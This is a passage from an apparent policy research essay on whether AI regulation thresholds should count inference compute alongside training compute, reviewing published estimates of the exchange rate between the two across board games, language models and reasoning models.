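There is still a good argument for counting reach, because many copies of a model can do more harm than a few in a cyberattack or disinformation campaign. Ord calls the number of copies a key parameter for AI governance, because it affects how much a new model can change the world on the day it is ready. He cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it.

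Reach and per-task inference also trade off against each other because they use the same chips. As Ord points out, using 100 times more inference on each task means a given set of chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. D would be the same either way, so a regulator who saw only D could not tell a million copies giving quick answers from ten thousand copies reasoning at length, although they pose different risks.

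For a regulator who wants one number for capability and reach together, a product of the two kinds of compute is better than a sum. In an article on why AI could bring increasing returns to scale, Epoch AI derives a formula for the total output of all the copies of a model. It assumes that doubling inference compute doubles output, since twice as many copies can work, and that one order of magnitude of training compute can be traded for a constant number, r, of orders of magnitude of inference compute. Output is then proportional to D × T^r, where D is inference compute and T is training compute. If r is 1, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output, while the weighted sum only doubles. The formula suits work that many copies can share, such as writing routine code. It is of little use for a problem that no copy can solve, and Epoch AI notes that the trade-off between training and inference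 usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude.

Counting reach also makes it harder to decide when legal duties should begin. Developers know a model's training compute before release, an advantage that Heim and Koessler stress, but deployment compute accumulates only after release. If the model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP gave a billion short answers a day, it would cross the European threshold after five days, even though the model itself had not changed.

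### How much the sum would add in practice

The email example assumes a small model with enormous use. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that developers who keep costs down should spend similar amounts on training and inference. If they do, adding inference compute with a weight of 1 would seldom bring the total far above training compute alone.

Suppose one order of magnitude of training compute can replace one order of magnitude of inference compute. A developer that uses 10^21 FLOP for training and 10^23 for inference could instead use ten times as much for training and a tenth as much for inference. Performance would stay the same, but the total would fall from 1.01 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

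More generally, suppose b OOM of training compute trade for a OOM of inference compute, so that r = a/b. Total compute is lowest when a small step along the equal-capability curve adds as much of one kind of compute as it removes of the other, which means a × D = b × T. The developer then uses a/(a + b) of its compute for training and b/(a + b) for inference.

With a = 1.4 and b = 1, training takes 58% of the total and inference 42%, so the sum T + D is about 1.7 times training compute. If every developer followed this rule, a threshold of 10^25 on the sum would cover the same models as a training threshold of about 5.8 × 10^24. Giving inference a larger weight would not separate the models any better. With a weight of 10, each developer's total would be about 8 times its training compute, and the ranking of models would stay the same.

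The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact exchange rate, r. Epoch AI calculates that r would have to be below 0.1 or above 10 for the two amounts of compute to differ by more than an order of magnitude. As a rough check, it uses a statement by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training a model at the time took around 10 trillion tokens, each requiring about three times as much compute as a generated token, so training and a year of inference used similar amounts of compute. The comparison ignores differences between the models.

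The argument assumes that the trade-off still holds near the developer's actual choices and that the developer can predict demand perfectly. Epoch AI admits that the second assumption is false in practice. If a small model becomes unexpectedly popular after its developer has finished training it, D can grow far beyond T. D could also far exceed T if developers had already used every known way to save inference compute by training more. The analysis also leaves out the falling price of compute and the limits that memory places on inference.

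In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) work through the same decision for individual models. They look for the model size and amount of training data that minimize total training and inference compute for a given quality, which is the sum with a weight of 1. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to process 2 trillion tokens for users. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data instead would save 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 17% of the total. The best choice depends on expected demand, so two models of identical quality can have very different sums only because one developer expected more customers.

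It is also not entirely clear what T should include. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) points out that developers also spend compute on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. If the final run took half of a developer's R&D compute and the rest grew in proportion to it, a cost-minimizing developer would spend about 1.4 times as much compute on inference as on the final run. The sum would then be about 2.4 times the final run's compute, still well under one order of magnitude larger.

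The sum does have one advantage over a threshold on training alone. Suppose a developer would normally use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a popular model and about 8.6 × 10^24 to run it. To get under the European threshold of 10^25 on training, it could cut training to 9 × 10^24 and raise inference by half across the whole service. At an exchange rate of 1.4, performance would stay the same and total compute would rise by only about 6%. A threshold of 10^25 on the sum would still cover the model, because the added deployment compute would more than offset the cut in training. The sum captures this substitution only when the developer adds inference to a very large number of requests. When one customer uses a lot of inference on a few problems, total deployment compute (D) barely changes.

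## What exchange rates have controlled experiments found?

Most published results imply a value between about 0.8 and 2 for r, the exchange rate in the product formula. The rate depends heavily on how hard the question is and on whether the answers are easy to check. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped so little that no useful rate exists. Most of the experiments used models far smaller than any the laws cover.

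### A board game, 2021

The oldest of these measurements comes from Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board until one connects their two sides. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex with AlphaZero, which combines self-play and search much as AlphaGo Zero did. Every search during training covered 64 positions. After training, Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions, with larger searches using more inference compute, and rated the programs by playing them against one another.

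On a nine-by-nine board, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about 15 times less inference compute at the same playing strength. The logarithm of 15 is 1.18, so r is about 1.2. The trade ended when the search was down to a single position, because inference compute could not be cut any further. The result surprised Jones, who had expected better play to require much less added inference compute than added training compute, because a search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it in all of them.

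Jones's largest training runs used about 10^17 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the European threshold, so his rate alone is weak evidence about language models. Later writers have still applied it to language models. Ord's October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* cites Jones and Epoch AI for the claim that matching a 100-fold increase in training takes roughly 1,000 times as much inference. Jones's figure gives 15 × 15, or 225 times. A factor of 1,000 would mean a rate of 1.5, which is close to one of Epoch AI's estimates but not to Jones's.

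Ord's earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, was more accurate. It equated one order of magnitude (OOM) of inference with 0.5 to 1 OOM of pretraining, and Jones's result works out at 0.85. The difference affects Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning, which he thinks needs twice as many OOM as inference for the same gain. He therefore squares his later figure of 1,000 and concludes that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning. Squaring 225, the equivalent figure from Jones's result, gives about 50,000.

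### Estimates for five techniques, 2023

Most of the proposed formulas rely on estimates from *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023). The report covers five techniques, one of which appears twice in the table that Epoch AI later reprinted. The table's two middle columns give the greatest range over which each technique can trade between training and inference compute, and dividing one by the other gives an average exchange rate.

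| Technique | Training, OOM | Inference, OOM | Average rate | As models grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the balance of model size and training data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Range stays the same |
| Tree search in games | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 | Range shrinks to zero near perfect play |
| Pruning | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 | Range grows slightly |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | 2 | Range grows |
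| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 | Range stays the same |
| Chain of thought | No estimate | No estimate | None | Unknown |

The exchange rate can vary across the range that an average covers. According to an AI-generated abstract of the report, tree search trades 1.6 orders of magnitude of inference compute for one order of magnitude of training compute when play is weak, and the trade reverses when play is strong.

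The table also describes how developers used each technique in 2023, but this description is out of date. According to the table, developers trained models with as little compute as possible for a given performance, and rarely used repeated sampling or chain of thought. They have since moved to smaller models trained on far more data, and reasoning models routinely write long chains of steps.

As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to save around one order of magnitude (OOM) of either kind of compute in exchange for somewhat more than one OOM of the other. Ruiloba Portilla puts their estimate at 1 to 2 OOM of inference for about one of training. Combining techniques can raise the saving to 2 or 3 OOM. In at least some cases, two techniques together saved as much as the sum of their separate savings, but Villalobos and Atkinson thought such cases were exceptional.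 For example, pruning a model and training a smaller one on more data both reduce the parameter count, so a developer who has done one gains less from the other. Villalobos and Atkinson expected a third technique to add little.

Cheap checking extends the range much further. Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem on any one attempt. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

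1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, a million attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct one. A program that tests every attempt automatically can find it, which makes all six orders of magnitude (OOM) of extra inference useful. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that this could replace three OOM of training compute in tasks such as writing a program that passes automatic tests or finding a formal mathematical proof. Without an automatic test, somebody has to find the correct answer among a million candidates, and the range drops to 1.45 OOM of extra inference replacing one OOM of training compute.

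They did not expect many economically important tasks to have answers that are easy to check, but they named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions. Hacking is one of the abilities regulators worry about most. A formula that stopped counting inference at 1.45 OOM, the limit for tasks whose answers are hard to check, would treat the extra inference as equivalent to only one OOM of training, even on a task where it could be equivalent to three.

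### A small model against one 14 times larger, 2024

The best-known direct comparison for language models is by Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They gave a version of Google's PaLM 2 extra inference compute on 500 high-school competition mathematics problems and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered each problem once. The smaller model could revise its answer repeatedly, or search through possible solutions while a second model scored each step. Using whichever approach worked best at each level of difficulty did as well as generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, with as little as a quarter of the compute.

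They made the comparison at equal total FLOP. Let N be the smaller model's parameters, D_p its pretraining tokens and D_i all the tokens it will generate in use. Its pretraining takes 6 × N × D_p FLOP and its inference takes 2 × N × D_i. A model M times larger, trained on the same data, multiplies both costs by M. The smaller model can match that total if it multiplies its inference by:

M + 3 × (D_p ÷ D_i) × (M − 1)

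The M covers the larger model's more expensive answers, and the rest is the money saved on pretraining, spread over all the questions. The fewer tokens the developer expects to generate, the more extra inference each question gets. Snell and colleagues tested three ratios of inference tokens to pretraining tokens. With M set to 14, the formula gives these amounts:

| Inference tokens ÷ pretraining tokens | Inference available to the smaller model | In OOM |
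|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times a single answer | 2.4 |
| 0.79 | 63 times | 1.8 |
| 22 | 16 times | 1.2 |

The researchers sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty by how often the smaller model got them right in 2,048 attempts. On easy questions, the smaller model generally did better than the larger one even at the highest ratio, where it had only 16 times its usual inference. On medium questions, it did better when the ratio was low. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little, and the larger model was the better use of compute. Snell and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of compute are not "1-to-1 'exchangeable'".

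The paper does not calculate an exchange rate, but its results put upper limits on it. The larger model took 14 times as much training compute, or 1.15 OOM more. If 1.2 OOM of inference was enough to make up for that on easy questions, r was at most about 1.05. If 2.4 OOM was enough on medium questions, r was at most about 2.1.

The ratio of inference to pretraining tokens helps a developer judge which model is cheaper, but it matters much less to a regulator, because a customer with one important problem can buy 258 times the usual inference whatever the developer planned for everyone else. In this study, "pretraining is more effective" therefore means only that pretraining would achieve the same result at a lower cost.

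The experiment's design favored the smaller model. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned it to revise and check solutions, because ordinary models of the time did this badly, and they did not count the 2,048 attempts per question used to judge difficulty. The larger model had more parameters but was trained on no more data, so it was probably not the best model that its training compute could have produced.

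Later studies also found that the result depends on the question and the method. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with one billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on the same kind of mathematics problems. The best way to use the extra inference varied with the model, the difficulty of the problem and the second model that scored the steps. An exchange rate ought to include the compute used to train and run that second model. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared methods on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that no single method was best throughout. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model of learning and reaches a similar conclusion, that extra inference compute helps more than extra training compute when the scoring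 is good and the task is easy enough.

### Finding a right answer and recognizing it

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested repeated sampling with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They distinguish coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, from precision, the ability to pick out the right attempt. When an automatic checker can identify the right attempt, coverage is the final score. On a set of real software faults, where the software's own tests can check each repair, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

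Mathematics word problems have no such checker. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, reached a coverage of 82.9% with 100 attempts at competition problems and 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried selecting the final answer by majority vote, with a model that scores answers, and with a mixture of the two. Over the same range, the best of these methods improved accuracy from 40.50% to 41.41%, so two more orders of magnitude of inference compute raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

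A study that reports only coverage therefore gives the exchange rate for a perfect checker. Real checkers can make mistakes, even when they are automatic. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the software problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same repair. They also examined 122 competitive programming problems and found that the tests for 35 of them rejected solutions known to be correct. Better checkers may narrow the gap for mathematics, though. The researchers read 105 of Llama's solutions to grade-school problems that reached the right answer, and over 90% followed valid steps, which a good checker could use to recognize them.

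Brown and colleagues also compared the 8-billion-parameter Llama with the 70-billion-parameter one at equal inference compute, which allows the smaller model almost nine attempts for each one by the larger. The smaller model's coverage was always higher on grade-school problems, competition problems and formal proofs, but the larger model's was almost always higher on competitive programming. Meta trained both on about 15 trillion tokens, so their training compute differs by roughly the same factor as their size, 0.94 OOM. On the three mathematics tests, at most 0.94 OOM of extra attempts therefore made up for 0.94 OOM less training compute, an exchange rate of at most 1. For competitive programming, the rate was usually above 1.

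Some models cannot solve certain tasks even with repeated sampling. The researchers also tested Pythia, a family of older open models with up to 12 billion parameters. None of them solved a single competitive programming problem in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data contained less code. Pythia therefore has no exchange rate between training and inference compute on that task.

### Does the rate stay constant within one family?

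The product formula assumes that r is the same at every score, and Brown and colleagues found some support for this. When they plotted coverage against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale, models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted left or right. If the curves are parallel, a smaller model needs the same multiple of the larger model's attempts at every score, as a constant rate requires.

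Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, examined Pythia more closely and found a less regular pattern. They tested saved versions of eight models, covering about five orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, on 128 grade-school mathematics problems. Their fitted equation for a single attempt levels off at a success rate of about 14%, however much pretraining the model gets. With 100 or more attempts, this ceiling disappears. Under a constant exchange rate, enough training would always make up for fewer attempts, so the ceiling could not depend on the number of attempts.

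Extra pretraining also helped more when models made many attempts. Measured on a logarithmic scale, ten times more pretraining removed about a quarter of the shortfall that pretraining could remove with one attempt, and more than half with 10,000. The 14% ceiling is specific to Pythia and its training data, since Llama 3 8B solves most such problems on a typical attempt. But the result suggests that an exchange rate measured with a few attempts may be wrong for thousands.

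Comparing early and late versions of one model avoids having to adjust for the extra compute that larger models use per attempt. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (Amer, Dialameh and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. On a set of programming problems, an early version trained with 92% less compute did as well with eight attempts as the finished model did with one, counting a problem as solved if any of the eight was right. Eight attempts are 0.9 OOM of inference and the saving is 1.12 OOM of training, which implies a rate of about 0.8 OOM of inference per OOM of training.

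Their results for Pythia are less convincing. Amer and colleagues report that a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia stopped a little over halfway through training scored 8.84% with eight attempts, against 6.8% for a finished model more than twice its size. But they also report that the stopped model scored 8.5% without extra attempts, so it was already ahead. By the end of its training, its score had fallen to 6.7%. Differences between scores this low are too erratic to give an exchange rate.

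Amer and colleagues also calculate how long stopping training early saves compute overall. In one of their examples, the developer of a model meant for 3 trillion training tokens does only 40% of the training and then uses eight times the inference on every request. The extra inference cancels the saving after about 1.5 billion answers of 1,024 tokens. They assume that a training token takes six times as much compute as a generated one, but the usual rules of thumb give three times, which halves the number of answers. A popular service giving a billion answers a day would reach either figure within two days, so stopping early suits models that few people use.

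### Small models trained on much more data

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, ask how a developer should train a model that it intends to sample many times. They call their answer Train-to-Test scaling. It extends the standard equation for prediction error with a term for the number of attempts, k:

L = L₀ + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b + G ÷ k^g

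L falls as the chance of at least one right answer rises. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and k is the number of attempts. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. The developer's training budget limits 6 × N × D and its inference budget limits 2 × N × k, so a model half the size can make twice as many attempts. The researchers also fitted an equation that predicts the success rate directly, and it led to the same advice.

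The exchange rate in this equation isn't constant. More attempts shrink only the last term, and each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks it by less than the one before. A model that already makes many attempts must therefore multiply them by a larger factor to replace the next order of magnitude of training compute. As a result, the equal-capability curve bends, whereas the product formula gives a straight line.

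Roberts and colleagues fitted the equations to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and tested them on eight simple tasks, including school science questions and short arithmetic problems. They trained 21 of the models themselves, on far more data than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. They compared the best of these 21 with the best conventionally trained models, at the same training compute (2.56 × 10^19 FLOP) and the same inference budget.

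The small models trained on extra data scored higher than the conventional models on all eight tasks, although on one the scores were only 0.14% and 0.07%. In a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9%, and the best conventional model, with 455 million, scored 27.3%. By the rules of thumb, the smaller model had trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, and could make 27 attempts, while the larger had trained on about 9 billion, or 21 per parameter, and could make two. After fine-tuning, the small models still scored higher on all three tasks tested, although the optimal amount of extra data, according to the equations, was somewhat smaller.

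These two models count the same under a threshold on training FLOP, and so would much larger pairs. With 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, a developer could train either a compute-optimal model with about 270 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens or a 42-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens, the amount that Amer and colleagues list for Alibaba's Qwen3. The smaller model could make more than six attempts with the compute the larger one uses for a single attempt. If the finding holds at that scale, the smaller model would be more capable under heavy sampling, even though both would have the same training FLOP count under the law.

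Conversely, a developer that expects many users and trains a small model for longer, as in Sardana and colleagues' example, may use up to 1.2 OOM more training compute for equally good single answers, by the 2023 estimates. The small model could then cross a threshold that a larger, equally good one would stay under. Training compute overstates the small model's ability on ordinary requests, compared with a compute-optimal model, and understates what it can do with many attempts.

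These experiments are far removed from the models that the laws cover. Roberts and colleagues extend their predictions to 10^25 FLOP, more than five orders of magnitude beyond their largest training run, and their scores assume a perfect checker. However, developers already train models on many tokens per parameter. Google trained Gemma 7B, for example, on 6 trillion tokens, or about 860 per parameter.

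### The rates side by side

For studies that compare models of different sizes, the table gives inference compute as a multiple of what the smaller model uses to produce one answer. The rates for Snell et al., Brown et al. and Amer et al. are calculated from their results.

| Study | System and task | Method | Training, OOM | Inference, OOM | Rate | Range tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 2021 | AlphaZero networks, Hex | Tree search | 1 | 1.18 | 1.2 | Searches of 1 to 512 positions |
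| Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023 | Tasks with expensive checking | Repeated sampling | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 | Estimated limit of the trade |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023 | Tasks with cheap checking | Repeated sampling | 3 | 6 | 2 | Estimated limit of the trade |
| Snell and colleagues, 2024 | PaLM 2, easy mathematics | Revision or search | 1.15 | At most 1.2 | At most 1.05 | Two model sizes |
| Snell and colleagues, 2024 | PaLM 2, medium mathematics | Revision or search | 1.15 | At most 2.4 | At most 2.1 | Two model sizes |
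| Snell and colleagues, 2024 | PaLM 2, hardest mathematics | Revision or search | 1.15 | Very little benefit | None | Two model sizes |
| Brown and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 3, mathematics and proofs | Repeated sampling, perfect checker | 0.94 | At most 0.94 | At most 1 | Up to 10,000 attempts |
| Brown and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 3, competitive programming | Repeated sampling, automatic tests | 0.94 | Usually over 0.94 | Usually over 1 | Up to 10,000 attempts |
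| Amer and colleagues, 2026 | TinyLlama, programming | Repeated sampling, automatic tests | 1.12 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Saved versions of one model |
| Roberts and colleagues, 2026 | 106 small models, eight tasks | Repeated sampling, perfect checker | Equal budgets | Equal budgets | Not constant | 5 to 901 million parameters |

The rates depend considerably on the unit used to count inference. In the comparison by Snell and colleagues, the larger model uses 14 times as much compute per token, so when the smaller model uses 258 times its usual inference, it uses only about 18 times as many FLOP as the larger model uses for a single answer. Counting in FLOP lowers the limit for medium questions from 2.1 to 1.1. For Llama 3 on mathematics, the smaller model needed no more inference FLOP than the larger one, so the rate in FLOP would be zero or less. Jones counted in FLOP, so his rate of 1.2 is not strictly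 comparable with the rates for language models.

A legal formula works better if it measures inference compute in multiples of what the model uses for a single ordinary attempt, rather than in FLOP. Roberts and colleagues' two models had the same training compute and the same inference budget in FLOP, so a product formula that used the same reference budget in FLOP for every model would rate them equal. If the reference were each model's own single attempt, a formula with an exchange rate of 1.4 would multiply the smaller model's training compute by about 11 and the larger model's by less than 2. The smaller model would then rank higher, so the formula would at least get their order right.

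The rate would still greatly affect which models are covered. For a model given 100 times its ordinary inference, a rate of 2 multiplies training compute by 10, while a rate of 0.8 multiplies it by about 316. Under the European threshold, a rate of 2 would therefore cover such models if they were trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, while a rate of 0.8 would cover those trained with more than about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

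## Does one exchange rate hold across reasoning models, tasks and years?

No single rate fits the reasoning models and agents that researchers tested in 2025 and 2026. Ruiloba Portilla's rate of 1.4 is closer to 1.2 by his own token counts, and it could have been 0.7 if he had counted FLOP instead of tokens. In other measurements, the value of extra inference differs between tasks and between models in one family, and it depends on choices developers make late in training.

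### Checking the rate of 1.4

Ruiloba Portilla took public test scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and matched them to Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The four tests were GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents. He sorted the results into bands of training compute, each half an OOM wide, from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP. He then split each band into eight ranges of token use and averaged the ten best scores in each range.

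This gives a curve of score against tokens for each band. On GPQA Diamond, the curve for models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reaches 70% at 111,300 tokens, and the curve for 10^24 FLOP does so at 1.6 million. He bases his rate on these two counts, which differ by a factor of 14.4 (1.16 OOM). A rate of 1.4 would require a factor of 25.

He doesn't convert the tokens into FLOP. Doing so would narrow the gap. If parameters grow with the square root of training compute, as in compute-optimal models, a model with ten times the training compute has about 3.2 times the parameters. The smaller model then uses only about 4.5 times as many FLOP as the larger one, so the rate is about 0.7.

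The square-root assumption may make this correction too large. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as its other open model, gpt-oss-20b, but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token. With a ratio like theirs, the rate in FLOP would be about 1. A formula that counts inference in multiples of each model's ordinary answer should use the rate in tokens, if those answers are about equally long.

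The width of the bands adds uncertainty. Two bands that start an OOM apart can contain models whose training compute differs by 0.5 to 1.5 OOM, so 1.16 OOM of tokens could mean a rate from 0.8 to 2.3. Most of the closed models' training figures are also estimates, and Ruiloba Portilla warns that the errors are large enough to affect the rate.

The two curves also contain different models. The token counts appear to be totals for the test's 198 questions. If the testers asked each question once, the models used about 560 and 8,100 tokens per question, which are typical of an ordinary model and a reasoning model respectively. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that, on GPQA and two mathematics tests, a reasoning model performs as well as an ordinary model with ten times the training compute. Reasoning training could therefore explain much of the gap between the two bands, in which case the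 comparison doesn't show what happens when a given model writes more.

On the long-document test, models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed one order of magnitude more tokens than models trained with 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, an exchange rate of about 1. Ruiloba Portilla also found that models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. He concludes that training thresholds remain useful and that Ord's example is somewhat less worrying.

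### Plateaus in every period

To see whether the plateaus persist, Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results by the half-year of each model's release. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens shrank steadily with later releases on AIME but fluctuated on the other tests.

These plateaus can't supply the cap on inference, I_max, that the product formula needs. Each point on a curve can come from a different set of models, so the curve may flatten because the models that generate the most tokens are not the best ones, even if each of them would improve with more tokens. Scores also flatten as they approach the maximum. The data also don't capture repeated sampling, which Ruiloba Portilla leaves to later research.

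### Slopes within one family

The exchange rate at any point is the ratio of two slopes:

r = (points gained per OOM of training) ÷ (points gained per OOM of inference)

For one rate to hold everywhere, both slopes must change in the same proportion from task to task and from model to model.

Ruiloba Portilla compared the inference slopes of the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released on the same day. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained them with 5.5 × 10^23 and 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Users can set either model to low or high reasoning effort, which let him measure how much each model's score rose as it used more tokens. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose 5.15 times as much per OOM of tokens as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on simulated customer-service requests, the smaller model gained more.

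For a given gain from training, the exchange rate on SciCode is 5.15 times higher if the inference slope comes from the smaller model than from the larger one. The exact figure is unreliable because each slope is calculated from only two scores. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the larger model benefits more on harder tests, which roughly fits how Epoch AI's difficulty index ranks the tests.

Scores rise more regularly with inference compute on some reasoning tests. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord finds that 100 times more inference often raises a model's score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 improved at this rate on versions of AIME, as did many of OpenAI's reasoning models on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles. Ord notes that scores for other combinations of model and test level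 off below 80% or rise at a different rate, often a slower one.

### Two kinds of training compute

The product formula has a single T for training compute, but a FLOP of reinforcement learning and a FLOP of pretraining do not improve a model equally. Ord compared the two charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He therefore estimated that reinforcement learning compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute to produce the same improvement.

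Later models fit this estimate. During o1's and o3's training, the score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as the amount of reinforcement learning grew by four orders of magnitude. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 matched o1's performance with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other tests. That would fit another tenfold increase, but Ord has no figure for GPT-5's reinforcement learning.

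Ord combines this with a rate of 1.5 for pretraining, which is higher than Jones's board-game result supports. One order of magnitude of pretraining compute is then worth 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference or 3 of reinforcement learning. The European and Californian laws add both kinds of training compute, so the exchange rate between total training compute and inference depends on which kind the developer increases. The table applies Ord's figures to three cases.

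| Increase | Effect on total training compute | Inference with the same benefit | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times more pretraining, when reinforcement learning is 1% of pretraining | 9.9 times | 1.5 OOM | 1.5 |
| Ten times more reinforcement learning, from 1% to 10% of pretraining | 1.09 times | 0.5 OOM | 13 |
| Ten times more reinforcement learning, from 100% to 1,000% of pretraining | 5.5 times | 0.5 OOM | 0.7 |

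In the second case, the developer adds only 9% to total training compute and gets the benefit of three times more inference. Ord uses much the same example to explain why early reasoning models gave developers such a large benefit for little extra training compute. The third case starts roughly where xAI said it was with Grok 4, and the same benefit then takes 5.5 times the total training compute.

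Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes the estimate for reinforcement learning. It objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes and that the slopes rest on few data points. Ord found a labelled version of the chart that confirms the hundredfold range, so the missing numbers matter less than the shortage of data points. Epoch AI also expects that training methods have improved since o1 and o3. In one study that used much less compute, a newer method's scores rose more than twice as fast as an older method's. If better methods doubled the slope in Ord's estimate, the rate in the third case would double to about 1.4.

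Epoch AI also argues that models need fewer tokens each year for the same result. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell only about threefold, because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive.

A fall in token use doesn't necessarily change the exchange rate. If a newer model needs a tenth of the tokens at every score, its curve moves sideways but keeps its slope. The reference inference budget then needs updating, but r can stay the same. Ord believes that the slope usually stays the same between generations of reasoning models, citing results on ARC-AGI. Some of the saving on FrontierMath may also come from additional training compute replacing inference compute, which wouldn't change the exchange rate.

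Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs. It adds that this training also lets models do some tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference. For the earlier model, there is therefore no exchange rate between training and inference compute on those tasks.

### Late training changes what inference can do

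In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the two benefits of reinforcement learning by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier Sonnet model, which he assumes was the starting point for 3.7.

| Test | Gain at equal answer length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest level of MATH, a competition mathematics test | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
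| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the reasoning model could benefit from chains up to 30 times as long. This probably took little training compute, since Ord estimates that reinforcement learning used about 1% as much compute as pretraining in the first reasoning models. So a small increase in T can greatly raise the plateau, although the product formula treats the two as separate.

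Late training can also lower the plateau. Developers usually limit the length of each attempt during reinforcement learning to save compute, and an attempt that reaches the limit without an answer earns no reward. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. Under the same limit, the trained model scored 34.8 points higher than the original on AIME problems, but with 64,000 tokens available it scored 30.2 points lower.

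The original model kept improving as its budget grew, but the trained one had learned to stop early. At the largest budget, the trained model used about 5,000 tokens per answer on average, compared with 27,000 for the original. Making it keep reasoning did not raise its AIME score at that budget. Zavidnyi and colleagues found the same pattern in small models from two other families, Gemma and Nemotron. The trained model's disadvantage was much smaller on other tasks. A version of Qwen trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens scored 2.2 points below the original on GPQA Diamond and 1.0 point below it on a programming test.

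The product formula can't describe this case. The original and trained versions of Qwen share their pretraining, so their training compute probably differs little, and the formula would give them about the same rating at any given budget. Yet each beat the other by at least 30 points at one of the two budgets. These models have about 4 billion parameters, and a leading developer might use much higher limits. Still, two models with the same size and nearly the same training compute can respond very differently to extra inference.

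### Why theory expects the rate to move

Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, offers a mathematical explanation for why better-trained models gain more from repeated sampling. In his simplified model of learning, the share of questions that remain unsolved after k attempts falls approximately as:

failure rate ≈ P × k^(−b)

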